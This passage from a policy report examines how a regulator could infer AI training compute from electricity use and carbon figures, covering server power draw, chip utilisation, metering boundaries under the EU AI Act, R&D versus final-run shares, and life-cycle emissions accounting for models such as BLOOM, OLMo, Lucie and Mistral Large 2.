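| Stress test of all processors | 8.4 kW | 82% |

Even a test designed to push every processor to its limit drew less than a server's rated 10.2 kW. A regulator who assumes that rating when the servers average 7.8 kW will underestimate how many hours of training the electricity powered, and the true compute will be 31% higher than the estimate. That error alone uses up the 30% margin that the Commission allows providers.

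To predict the real draw, Newkirk and colleagues fitted a curve to the readings:

power = idle power + β × log(x) ÷ (α + log(x))

Here x is the number of operations a server performs in one training step, meaning one round of adjusting the model's parameters. The fitted constants are α = 5.11 and, for language models, β = 6.89 kW. The curve is almost flat for large models, where ten times as many operations per step add less than 0.1 kW. When the researchers used the curve to predict energy use, the average error was about 11% for the jobs they had fitted it to and about 5% for four other jobs. Using the server's rated power instead gave an error of 37%. Using the rated power of the eight chips alone gave 27%, because that figure leaves out the other processors, the memory and the fans.

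A busy server draws roughly the same power whatever language model it is training, so its electricity use is a good record of how long it was busy. But the regulator cannot use the curve to work out the number of operations from the power draw, because the curve is so flat that a small change in power would correspond to an enormous change in x. The regulator therefore still needs to know the chips' utilisation.

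The largest job used only 512 chips, while developers now train their biggest models on tens of thousands. One of the 64-server jobs lasted about two minutes, and its average of 5.9 kW per server may reflect start-up more than training. Newkirk and colleagues also excluded the small-batch image model from the final fit because they reasoned that developers of commercial models would not run their chips so inefficiently. The 11% error therefore applies to well-run jobs.

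There is no comparable public study of Rubin, but Nvidia's plans suggest that its rating also overstates its draw. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100-megawatt site, which is 2.5 kW per chip for everything in the facility. If each chip drew 2.3 kW all the time, only 200 W would remain for its share of the other processors, the network and the cooling, so the designers probably expect a lower average.

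### Can power readings reveal utilisation?

Power drops when chips do less useful work, so a regulator might try to read utilisation from it. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured how closely the two are related. Their purpose was to predict power in computer simulations, but the same relationship would serve a regulator going the other way. (MFU, or model FLOPs utilisation, is utilisation as defined here. It leaves out recomputation, so it suits the legal count.)

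The researchers tested five Nvidia GPUs and one AMD GPU in almost 3,000 runs, varying the model, the number format, the length of the text and the batch size, which is the number of text sequences a chip processes at once. On every GPU, a straight line described the relationship between power and speed reasonably well, as expected from Kimpson and colleagues' formula, in which power is a fixed draw plus a part proportional to speed. The average error in predicted power was between 3.5% and 13.7%, depending on the GPU. When the researchers fitted a separate line for each combination of GPU, format and batch size, the error fell to about 1%, close to the variation between repeated runs of the same job.

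A percentage error in power becomes a larger percentage error in utilisation. On the A100, power rose by about 4.5 W for each percentage point of utilisation, and the single line for that chip had an average error of 11%. At 300 W, that error is 33 W, or about 7 percentage points of utilisation. If the true utilisation was 28%, a regulator could easily infer 21% or 35%, which would put the estimate of compute off by a quarter. With a 1% error in power, the regulator would be within one percentage point. The method could therefore work well, provided the developer disclosed the format and batch size and the regulator had tested the same chip with the same settings.

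Small batches are where energy per operation goes furthest astray. A chip that processes one sequence at a time spends most of its time fetching data from memory, which takes electricity but adds nothing to the count:

| GPU | Utilisation, batch of 1 | Power | Utilisation, batch of 128 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.4% | 189 W | 28.1% | 307 W |
| Nvidia L40 | 0.4% | 200 W | 31.8% | 315 W |
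| AMD MI210 | 1.2% | 72 W | 44.3% | 148 W |

On the A100, useful work rose about 70-fold between the two batch sizes while power rose by 62%, so the energy per operation fell by a factor of around 40. Large training runs are nowhere near this extreme, and developers who pay for their chips have good reason to avoid batches of one. The result still explains why waiting wastes so much energy. Chips that are loaded with work but stalled for data draw far more power than idle ones. By comparison, an H100 server that sat completely idle for a fifth of a run, at 1.8 kW instead of 7.8 kW, would raise the run's energy per operation by only 6%.

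A regulator should also be careful with the "GPU utilisation" that standard monitoring tools display, which is the share of time the chip is doing anything at all. Enskat and Wiesner found that it was already 40–55% on the Nvidia cards at a batch size of one, and 100% on the AMD card at every batch size. Using this figure in the formula for training compute could overstate the total many times over.

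All of these runs used a single GPU, so the study does not cover the power that chips in a large cluster use while exchanging data or waiting for one another. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters. The 1% is the error on the data used for fitting, and error is usually higher on new jobs.

### Estimating FLOP from hardware readings

Two small experiments have estimated training FLOP from hardware readings. In both, a researcher ran many short training jobs, counted their operations with a software tool based on matrix sizes, and checked whether an estimator without access to the training code could recover the count from the hardware readings.

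The earlier experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with a maximum draw of 25 W. It took two readings, the power of the processors and the activity of the memory controller. The later one used two V100s, data-centre GPUs from the generation before the A100, joined by a fast link. It added the traffic over that link as a third reading. The estimator for the two GPUs subtracts the energy that did not go into arithmetic and divides the rest by a fixed energy per operation:

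operations = (E − m × D − k × L − P × t) ÷ e

E is the energy used above the idle level, D the data moved to and from memory, L the data moved between the GPUs, and t the duration. The constants are m and k for the energy cost of moving data, P for the fixed overhead power, and e for the energy per operation. Specifications don't list these values, so the researcher fitted them to some of the jobs, using their known numbers of operations, and tested the estimator on the others. The researcher repeated this with 200 random divisions of the jobs so that the result would not depend on one favorable division.

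| | Jetson | Two V100s |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations tested | 21 | 88 |
| Share used for calibration | two thirds | two thirds |
| Number format | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| Error on held-out jobs | 4.5% (mean) | 10.4% (median, best version) |

On the V100, the formula had a median error of 15.1% when it used all three readings (power, memory activity and link traffic). Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, which suggests that the other two readings added more noise than information to a formula this simple. A small neural network that received all three readings, the duration and several ratios between them reduced the error to 10.4%. Errors on single jobs could be much larger. On the Jetson, the average error was low, but 59% of the random divisions contained at least one job with an error above 10%.

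Power alone did almost as well as everything together, which is encouraging because power is the easiest of these quantities to measure from outside. But much of this accuracy came from calibration. The held-out jobs used the same machine, number format and training script as the calibration jobs, and the researcher kept only configurations in which the GPUs were active at least 80% of the time. The constant e therefore already reflects the chip, the format and the typical utilisation. Judging by peak speeds and power ratings, a regulator who calibrated the estimator on A100s and applied it to H100s would count little more than half of the operations. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers without recalibrating could cause an error of similar size.

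Enskat and Wiesner reached the same conclusion about calibration from their six GPUs. The straight-line relationship held on all of them, but the slope differed by a factor of 3.7 between the AMD card and the A100. They consider one round of test runs enough to calibrate a new type of chip. A regulator with access to the hardware could do this with modest effort, but would have to repeat it for each new chip and probably for each major software change.

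### The accuracy of the conversion

A regulator who knows the chip, the number format and the utilisation should be able to convert electricity into operations with an error of roughly 10%. Newkirk and colleagues' power model and the V100 experiment use different methods, and both give errors near that figure. It is an average for cooperative conditions and modest numbers of chips, and the estimate for a single run could be off by 20%.

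The error grows quickly as information goes missing. Suppose a regulator knows that a run's chips used 5 GWh. The next table uses the chips' rated power to show how much training compute this could represent.

| What the regulator knows | Possible training compute |
|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, power within 10% | 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| H100s, 16-bit, utilisation between 20% and 60% | 5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
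| H100s, 8-bit or 16-bit, utilisation between 20% and 60% | 5 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Nothing about chip, format or utilisation | 3 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last range runs from an A100 at 20% utilisation to a Blackwell Ultra training in 4-bit numbers at the speed Nvidia measured for Llama 3.1 405B. The top of the range is 16 times the bottom, and Rubin would widen it further. The chip is the easiest unknown to determine, because purchase records or a site visit would show what is installed. The number format and utilisation can be found only in the developer's software and logs.

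A regulator can avoid relying on the developer's utilisation figure by calculating the most compute that the electricity could have powered. The fastest 8-bit H100 training speed that Nvidia lists is 822 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, and with the chips drawing only 76% of their rated power, 1.5 GWh would yield 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer whose H100s used 1.5 GWh could therefore have crossed the EU threshold only by training a fifth faster than Nvidia's listed speed. At 5 GWh the ceiling is 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the regulator would need the utilisation figure.

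## Which electricity belongs to the training run?

To check a developer's compute figure, a regulator needs to know how much electricity went into the operations that the law counts. Ordinary meters don't measure this separately. A building's meter includes cooling, networking equipment and other users' jobs, and even a meter on the training chips includes work that the EU leaves out of the total. The regulator therefore has to decide which equipment to include, and then which activities.

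### From the chip to the building

The chips use about half the electricity that a data centre draws to run them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* estimates the power demand of large clusters by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82, to account for the rest of the computing equipment, and then by PUE. The 1.82 comes from the specifications of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server. For PUE, Epoch AI cites an average of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres in the United States in 2023. The average for all US data centres that year was 1.43.

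Servers rarely reach their rated power, so the ratio of server power to chip power is different in real use. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that H100s averaged just over 600 W each during active training of OLMo, a series of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Newkirk and colleagues' eight-chip H100 server averaged 7.8 kW, or 975 W per chip, while training Llama 13B. The machines and models differ, but the two measurements suggest that a busy server draws about 1.6 times as much power as its chips.

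| Where the meter sits | Rated power per H100 | Ratio to chip | Power in use per H100 | Ratio to chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 700 W | 1 | 600 W | 1 |
| Server | 1,275 W | 1.8 | 975 W | 1.6 |
| Building, PUE 1.14 | 1,450 W | 2.1 | 1,110 W | 1.9 |
| Building, PUE 1.43 | 1,820 W | 2.6 | 1,390 W | 2.3 |

At rated power, H100 chips need 4.9 GWh to perform 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and the building's meter records about 10 GWh. A regulator who mistook the building total for the chip total would therefore infer about twice the true compute.

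Network switches and storage are often in separate racks from the servers. PUE counts them as computing equipment rather than overhead, so a developer who multiplies server readings by PUE leaves out their electricity and the electricity used to cool them. The building's meter includes both.

PUE adds little uncertainty at a modern site. The operators of the two OLMo clusters told Morrison and colleagues that the Texas cluster runs at 1.1 to 1.2, depending on how busy it is, and that the Iowa cluster averaged 1.12 over twelve months. Choosing the wrong value between 1.1 and 1.2 shifts the result by at most 9%. But a regulator who applied the national average of 1.43 to a site with a PUE of 1.14 would underestimate the computers' electricity, and therefore the compute, by 20%.

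Even careful researchers can lose track of which electricity a total includes. Morrison and colleagues report 269,000 GPU-hours and 196 megawatt-hours (MWh) for developing their models with 7 billion parameters. That is 729 W per chip, more than an H100's rated maximum, so the total must include something besides the chips. Dividing by the Texas cluster's PUE of 1.2 gives a plausible 607 W. For the models with 13 billion parameters, they report 191,000 GPU-hours and 116 MWh, which is 607 W per chip without any correction. The first total apparently includes the building's overhead and the second does not, yet the paper lists them in the same column and adds them together. A regulator who divided each total by its cluster's PUE would understate the second by 11%.

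### What the meter records and what the law counts

The European Commission has two definitions of training compute. For models outside the systemic-risk class, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model belongs in that class, the provider adds up "cumulative" compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Generating synthetic data (training examples written by a model) counts under the second definition but apparently not the first. A model can therefore have two correct compute totals, and a single electricity figure cannot match both.

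The table compares the cumulative total with the electricity a developer uses. The last two rows are not on the Commission's list of exemptions, but they follow from its definition.

| Activity | In the developer's electricity? | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the long first stage on general data | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for particular skills or behaviour | Yes | Yes |
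| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes, if the developer generates it | Yes |
| Training older models whose parameters go into the new one | Only if the developer trained them | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Yes, if the developer generates it | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Yes | No |
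| Experiments that only teach the staff something | Yes | No |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the new one (distillation) | Yes, if the developer trained it | No |
| Training reward models, which score the new model's answers | Yes | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Yes | No |
| Waiting for data and saving copies of the model | Yes | No operations to count |
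| Serving customers | Yes, on a shared cluster | No |

Most of the mismatches make electricity overstate compute, but two can make it understate compute. If a developer builds on parameters that another company trained, or pays to use another company's model to generate its private training data, the operations count towards the developer's total but the electricity is billed to someone else.

Whether the compute used to generate synthetic data legally counts toward a training run can depend on what the developer later does with the data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the full set to choose from. If an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards everything, none of the compute counts. The chips generate the discarded text in the same way in both cases, and the developer may decide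 what to keep weeks after the meter recorded the electricity.

Distillation can make the gap much wider. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and never releases it. The developer then uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model, including the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, which count as private synthetic data. At 10 GWh for every 10^25 FLOP, the project takes 35 GWh. A regulator with that figure would infer 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the released model is at half the threshold and the developer has followed the rules.

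Recomputation is the hardest exempt item to separate by metering, because it happens inside the training job, on the same chips and within the same second as the counted operations. A regulator can correct for it only with information about the training software.

The Act also leaves some doubt about when training ends. Recital 111 refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", but developers keep updating models after release. Erben and colleagues point out that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. An electricity record needs an end date, and the developer has some freedom to choose it.

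### How much goes into development?

Developers run many experiments before a full training run. They try different settings and mixtures of data, and train small models to predict how larger ones will perform. Morrison and colleagues believe they were the first to publish the energy cost of this work for a large language model. They logged GPU power on one server during each run, at intervals of less than a second, and multiplied by the number of servers, which ranged from two to 128. Because they measured only the GPUs, they treat their totals as lower bounds.

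The institute used 459 MWh for 813 development runs and 913 MWh to train its models in full, so development used a third of the total. The 913 MWh include about 84 MWh for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and did not release. If those six count as development, development's share rises to 40%.

The final training run of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model used 230 MWh, and the institute used another 116 MWh on 156 development runs at that size. A regulator who attributed all of this electricity to the released model would overestimate its training compute by half. Attribution is harder at 7 billion parameters, because the institute trained several models of that size and its 375 development runs served more than one of them, so arithmetic alone can't determine each model's share.

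Development takes a far larger share at commercial developers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange. For each company, they estimated the number of operations in the final training runs of its released models, converted this into chip-hours and then into rental costs, and divided those costs by the company's total spending on compute for research and development (R&D).

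| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | R&D total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The last column shows how far a regulator would overestimate training by counting all R&D electricity towards it, if electricity use were proportional to spending, which it probably is not. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during research, and idle chips cost as much to rent but draw less power, so final runs should account for a larger share of electricity than of spending. The R&D totals also include synthetic data generation, which counts towards the legal total if the data stay private. Correcting for both would lower the ratios by an unknown amount.

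These estimates are rough. The plausible cost of the final run for one MiniMax video model ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and without that family of models, final runs' share of MiniMax's total falls from 22.6% to about 12%. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend less on experiments because they can learn from what others have tried, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. Final runs make up 60–67% of the total for OLMo and around 10% for OpenAI, so a regulator has no standard percentage to apply to a developer's R&D electricity to find the part that went into a model.

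### Shared clusters and several sites

Developers also use their chips to answer customers' requests ("serving"), which may happen in the same building as training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, three times the level of a year earlier, and estimates that research and serving each took about half of its compute in 2025. The research share was higher in 2024.

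Anthropic's compute spending shifted towards research between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, so serving made up 40% of the total. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts serving at less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026. A regulator who applied the 2025 split to 2026 would have attributed too little electricity to research.

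Company totals are too large to reveal a single training run. At 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI's computers use 10 GWh in just over five hours, which is enough for 10^25 FLOP in the example above. They would use the 100 GWh needed for a run at California's threshold in little more than two days.

A regulator with the records of one cluster can make a better estimate, but has to divide the electricity between jobs. The simplest method is to divide it in proportion to chip-hours, which works only if all the chips draw similar power. Suppose half the servers in a building train a model at 8 kW each and the other half serve customers at 5 kW each. This method assigns 6.5 kW to every server and understates the training electricity by 19%. Meters on individual racks would avoid this error, as long as the operator kept training and serving on separate racks and recorded every change. Jobs would still share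 cooling, and the PUE of the Texas OLMo cluster shows that this overhead varies with the total load, so the overhead of a training job depends partly on the other jobs running.

Many developers do not control the electricity meters at the data centres they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus describes software that assigns its work to four kinds of chip across different cloud providers. Anthropic is also arranging data centres of its own, but its partners will secure the power and manage the buildings. Even an honest developer may therefore have to ask several companies for its electricity data.

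None of this means that a single training run is spread over several providers. The legal total can be, though, because it covers activities that need not happen together. A developer might pre-train a model at one site, generate synthetic data at another and fine-tune at a third. The regulator then has to convert each site's electricity separately and add up the results:

training compute = Σ (electricity at site ÷ (PUE of site × energy per operation at site))

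Electricity here means the energy, in joules, used by the jobs that are part of the training run. Applying a single average energy per operation to all the sites would be wrong if one had old chips and another had new ones, since the energy per operation can differ several-fold between them.

Missing a training site is a worse problem than using a poor conversion from electricity to compute. Suppose a training run uses 7 GWh at one provider and 5 GWh at another, and 10 GWh corresponds to 10^25 FLOP. The first provider's records would imply 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the second's 5 × 10^24. Each figure is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above it. A regulator who knew of only one provider would reach the wrong conclusion even if both providers' meter readings were accurate.

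### Would a standard reporting boundary solve the problem?

Much of this confusion would disappear if every developer used the same measurement boundary. The Commission could require developers to report the electricity entering the servers at each site, for every job whose operations count towards the legal total. They would list cooling, evaluations and experiments as separate entries. Regulators would no longer have to guess whether a figure covers the chips or the building, which would remove an error of a factor of two. A precise definition would also make it easier to prove that a developer had given a misleading answer.

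This is worth doing, but the standard would rely on the developer to classify its own jobs. Suppose a developer uses 12 GWh on work that counts and 60 GWh on experiments. If it labels 3 GWh of private data generation as a failed experiment, the first entry falls to 9 GWh, and the model's apparent training compute falls from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 9 × 10^24. The entry for experiments grows by only 5%, which would hardly attract attention. An auditor would have to examine what happened to the data, which the electricity records don't show.

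Some labels can also change later. An experiment is exempt while the staff only learn from it. If the developer then uses the experimental model's parameters as the starting point for a commercial model, the compute used to produce those parameters counts. A correct report could therefore become wrong, so the standard would need a rule for revising old entries.

Even a complete and honestly reported total would combine activities that need different amounts of electricity per operation. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because generating text leaves chips waiting more often. At utilisations of 25% and 10%, a chip would perform 40% as many operations in an hour of reinforcement learning as in an hour of pre-training, but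 its power draw would fall by much less. The regulator would need a separate electricity figure for each activity as well as for each site.

Environmental reporting and compute checks also need different electricity figures. Morrison and colleagues want developers to disclose the energy they use in development, because a figure for the final run alone leaves out much of the environmental impact. A standard written for environmental reporting would rightly include failed experiments and abandoned models, but counting them would introduce errors when checking compute. One standard can serve both purposes only if developers itemise their electricity use instead of reporting only a total. The Commission's planned framework for measuring AI's energy use would have to require this from the start.

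Regulators don't need to work out which electricity went to which training run when a developer is small enough. All the OLMo runs, including development, used 1.37 GWh. The fastest 8-bit training speed that Nvidia lists for the H100 is 822 trillion operations per second, about 42% of the chip's theoretical peak. If the institute had trained only on H100s at that speed, with the chips drawing 76% of their rated power, it could have performed about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP with that electricity. No OLMo model can plausibly have reached the 10^25 FLOP threshold, whichever runs are counted toward it. By the same calculation, OpenAI uses enough electricity to pass the threshold within hours, so the regulator again has to know what each job was for.

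## What changes when the carbon figure covers the whole life cycle?

Dividing a carbon figure by an emission factor gives the right electricity use only if all the carbon came from generating electricity and the emission factor covers the same stages of generation as the carbon figure. Life-cycle accounting can violate both conditions, because people use "life cycle" in two senses.

A model's life-cycle footprint includes embodied emissions, which come from making, transporting and disposing of the chips, servers and buildings. A life-cycle emission factor for electricity counts emissions from extracting the fuel and building the power station as well as from burning the fuel, and sometimes accounts for electricity lost in the grid. A carbon figure can be life-cycle in either sense, both or neither.

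If the figure includes embodied emissions, the regulator has to subtract them before dividing:

electricity = (carbon figure − embodied emissions) ÷ emission factor

### What BLOOM's carbon figures imply

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers completed in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) puts the emissions of the model's final training run at 24.7 or 50.5 tonnes, depending on what was counted.

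The lower figure covers only the GPUs' electricity use. The researchers multiplied 1.08 million GPU-hours by the A100's rated power of 400 W and by an emission factor of 57 g/kWh. The higher figure adds 14.6 tonnes for idle consumption (electricity for the network, storage, cooling and servers that are on but not in use) and 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing the servers and GPUs. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 Amazon paper by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, also counts the project's other experiments, failed runs and evaluations, which brings the total to 123.8 tonnes.

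The table shows how much electricity a regulator would infer by dividing each total by 57 g/kWh.

| What the figure covers | Carbon figure | Inferred electricity |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs at rated power | 24.7 t | 433 MWh |
| The above plus idle consumption | 39.3 t | 690 MWh |
| The above plus manufacturing | 50.5 t | 886 MWh |
| The whole project | 123.8 t | 2,170 MWh |

A regulator who mistook the full footprint of 50.5 tonnes for the GPUs' emissions would infer twice the electricity the GPUs used. Someone who mistook the GPUs' 24.7 tonnes for the full footprint, and counted only the GPUs' 49% share of it, would infer 212 MWh, half the correct figure.

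The two published figures differ by 25.8 tonnes, of which only 11.2 come from manufacturing. The rest comes from electricity use, so a regulator who subtracted the whole difference as hardware emissions would leave out more than a third of the run's electricity.

Even the 690 MWh figure is probably too high. When Luccioni and colleagues measured the system during training, it drew 200 kW, of which 91 kW was idle consumption. Over the run's 2,820 hours, 200 kW comes to 564 MWh. The 690 MWh figure adds the measured idle power to the GPUs' rated power, which already includes what they draw when idle, so it seems to count some electricity twice. The rated power also overstates what the GPUs drew.

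### How accountants divide up a chip's manufacture

A server outlasts any one training run, so accountants have to decide how much of its manufacture to charge to that run. They usually divide it by time:

embodied emissions of a run = manufacturing emissions × hours the run used ÷ (lifetime in hours × share of time in use)

For BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues assumed manufacturing emissions of 2,500 kg per server and 150 kg per GPU, and that the hardware would last six years at 85% use. This gives 56 g per hour of server time and 3 g per hour of GPU time. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) uses a similar method for Moshi, a speech model.

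Estimates of manufacturing emissions don't always agree. Nvidia's figures put the manufacture of an H100 at 164 kg CO2e, including the chip's share of the board that holds eight of them. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates 225 kg by adding up the emissions of the processor, the memory and the other parts. Its estimate is higher because of memory, which accounts for 176 kg, compared with 68 kg in Nvidia's figures. For the older A100 with 40 GB of memory, the paper's estimate of 123 kg is close to the 126 kg in a study for ADEME, France's environment agency.

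Assumptions about hardware lifetime differ more. *The Environmental Impacts of Machine Learning Training Keep Rising Evidencing Rebound Effect* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) assumes that hardware lasts three years and is busy half the time. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) spreads the impact of manufacturing the computers over ten years. Lucie 7B was also trained on Jean Zay, whose operators move machines to lighter work after five or six years of intensive computing. The next table applies these assumptions, and BLOOM's, to one hour on an H100.

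| Lifetime and share of use | Total hours of use | Embodied emissions per hour, 164 kg chip | Embodied emissions per hour, 225 kg chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, 50% | 13,000 | 12 g | 17 g |
| 6 years, 85% (BLOOM) | 45,000 | 3.7 g | 5.0 g |
| 10 years, 88% (Lucie) | 77,000 | 2.1 g | 2.9 g |

The manufacturing carbon attributed to an hour of use on the same chip can be 2.1 g or 17 g. The assumed lifetime and use of the chip affect this figure far more than the disagreement over the total carbon emitted in making it.

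These choices affect published totals. Morand and colleagues (2025) estimate that training GPT-4 took 57 million hours on A100s and 32.8 GWh of electricity, including cooling. They attribute 12.2 kilotonnes of emissions to the electricity and 3.3 to the hardware. With BLOOM's hardware lifetime and share of use, the hardware emissions would fall to about 1 kilotonne. A regulator who divided the total footprint by the study's emission factor of 0.37 kg/kWh would infer 42 GWh under the three-year rule and 35 GWh under BLOOM's assumptions, even though the training run used the same amount of electricity in both cases.

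None of these rules tracks operations, because they assign embodied emissions by the hour. An H100 that trains Llama 3.1 405B at Nvidia's listed speed performs four times as many operations per hour as one that trains Qwen3 30B, but both are assigned the same embodied emissions per hour. Electricity use falls somewhat when a chip waits for data, but the embodied emissions assigned to each hour don't, and they can rise for reasons unrelated to the developer. If a data centre's other customers leave its chips idle and average use drops from 85% to 50%, each hour of use is assigned 70% more embodied emissions.

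Accountants could allocate manufacturing emissions to training runs by the number of operations performed instead of the hours of hardware use. Each run's share would then be exactly proportional to its training compute. But the developer would have to supply the number of operations first, so a regulator would learn nothing new by calculating compute from the emissions figure.

Bashir and colleagues take the allocation one step further, from training to use. They want to spread a model's training emissions over the requests it answers:

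training emissions per request = total training emissions ÷ requests over the model's lifetime

When a model is released, nobody knows how many requests it will handle over its lifetime. Companies in one sample replaced or withdrew models after 13 to 25 months, and the developer of an open model may never learn how much people use it. This uncertainty, together with the choice of boundary and unit of use, can put two defensible figures for the same model more than a hundredfold apart. A regulator who had only the per-request figure would need the developer's forecast of lifetime requests to calculate the training carbon, and would then still have to estimate the electricity used.

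### Why a clean grid makes the problem worse

The grid strongly affects how much embodied emissions distort the inferred electricity. In a 2025 study, Morand and colleagues estimated that embodied emissions made up between 12% and 58% of training emissions across the models they examined, with a median of 23%. They attribute most of the variation to differences in the carbon intensity of national grids.

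Lucie is close to the upper end. Léobet and colleagues calculate that the part of Jean Zay that trained it gets 46% of its annual emissions from manufacturing and 54% from electricity. BLOOM was trained at the same computing centre, but its embodied share was only 22%. The shares differ partly because Lucie's researchers used an emission factor of 21.7 g/kWh, compared with 57 for BLOOM, and partly because they counted the manufacture of storage, cooling and power equipment. Making this equipment produced about twice the emissions of making the computers, and BLOOM's researchers had no data on most of it.

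Training Lucie took 574,564 GPU-hours, or about 520 MWh at the site's average consumption. The next table compares the run's carbon footprint with that of an identical run on a grid at 400 g/kWh.

| | France, 21.7 g/kWh | A grid at 400 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from electricity | 11.3 t | 208 t |
| Embodied emissions | 9.8 t | 9.8 t |
| Total | 21.1 t | 218 t |
| Electricity inferred from the total | 972 MWh | 544 MWh |
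| Overestimate | 87% | 5% |

A regulator who forgot about embodied emissions would hardly notice on the dirtier grid. In France, the same oversight would almost double the estimate.

Subtracting the embodied emissions helps, but they are uncertain too. The accounting method that Léobet and colleagues follow suggests an overall uncertainty of about 20%. If their estimate of embodied emissions were off by 20%, the inferred electricity use would be off by 17% in France and 1% on the grid at 400 g/kWh.

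### Mistral's combined figure

The French developer Mistral AI went further than most companies by publishing a life-cycle study of its Large 2 model. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that the model had caused 20.4 kilotonnes of emissions by January 2025. Mistral presents this as the training footprint, but it also covers 18 months of use.

In Mistral's breakdown, reproduced by Willison (2025), training and use account for 85.5% of the emissions and hardware manufacture for 11%. Bashir and colleagues cite Mistral's study for an embodied share of 14.5%, but that figure includes everything outside training and use, not just hardware. The hardware figure is approximate because, according to Mistral, nobody has yet produced a reliable life-cycle inventory for GPUs. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, Carbone 4, the consultancy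 that carried out the study, calls on Nvidia and others in the supply chain to publish more data.

When a life-cycle carbon figure is used to estimate training compute, combining training with use adds more error than including the hardware. Suppose all of Mistral's electricity came from a grid at 0.4 kg/kWh. Dividing the full 20.4 kilotonnes by that factor gives 51 GWh, and dividing only the 85.5% from training and use gives 44 GWh. But training would have used 9 GWh if it took a fifth of the 44 GWh, and 35 GWh if it took four fifths. At 10 GWh for every 10^25 FLOP, the first estimate is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the second is above it.

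Mistral publishes a figure for use alone, 1.14 g for a 400-token answer from its assistant. A regulator who knew how many answers the model had produced could estimate the emissions from use and subtract them from the combined total. Mistral also proposes requiring developers to report the impact of training separately, which would be much more useful here.

### Direct and life-cycle emission factors

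"Life cycle" can also refer to the electricity rather than the computers. The International Energy Agency's standard emission factors cover only emissions from the fuel that power stations burn. The IEA's *Life cycle Upstream Emission Factors 2025* (2025) describes a separate database of factors for the rest of the life cycle. A company can add either the emissions from extracting, processing and transporting fuel, or all upstream emissions, which also include those from building and dismantling the power stations. It can then add emissions for electricity lost in the grid.

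*Technology-specific Cost and Performance Parameters* (Schlömer, Bruckner and colleagues, 2014), an annex to a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, gives both direct and life-cycle emissions for each technology. Newer life-cycle ranges come from a 2022 study by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, which Nucleation Capital summarises. All values are in grams of CO2e per kWh, and the IPCC values are medians.

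| Technology | Direct, IPCC | Life cycle, IPCC | Life cycle, UNECE range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 760 | 820 | 751–1,095 |
| Gas | 370 | 490 | 403–513 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 12 | 5.1–6.4 |
| Hydroelectric | 0 | 24 | 6–147 |
| Onshore wind | 0 | 11 | 7.8–16 |
| Solar panels, utility scale (IPCC) or all types (UNECE) | 0 | 48 | 8–83 |

For coal, burning the fuel causes nearly all the emissions, so the two IPCC values differ by only 8%. For gas, they differ by 32%, mainly because methane escapes on the way to the power station. The other technologies burn nothing, so all their emissions come from the stages that a direct factor leaves out.

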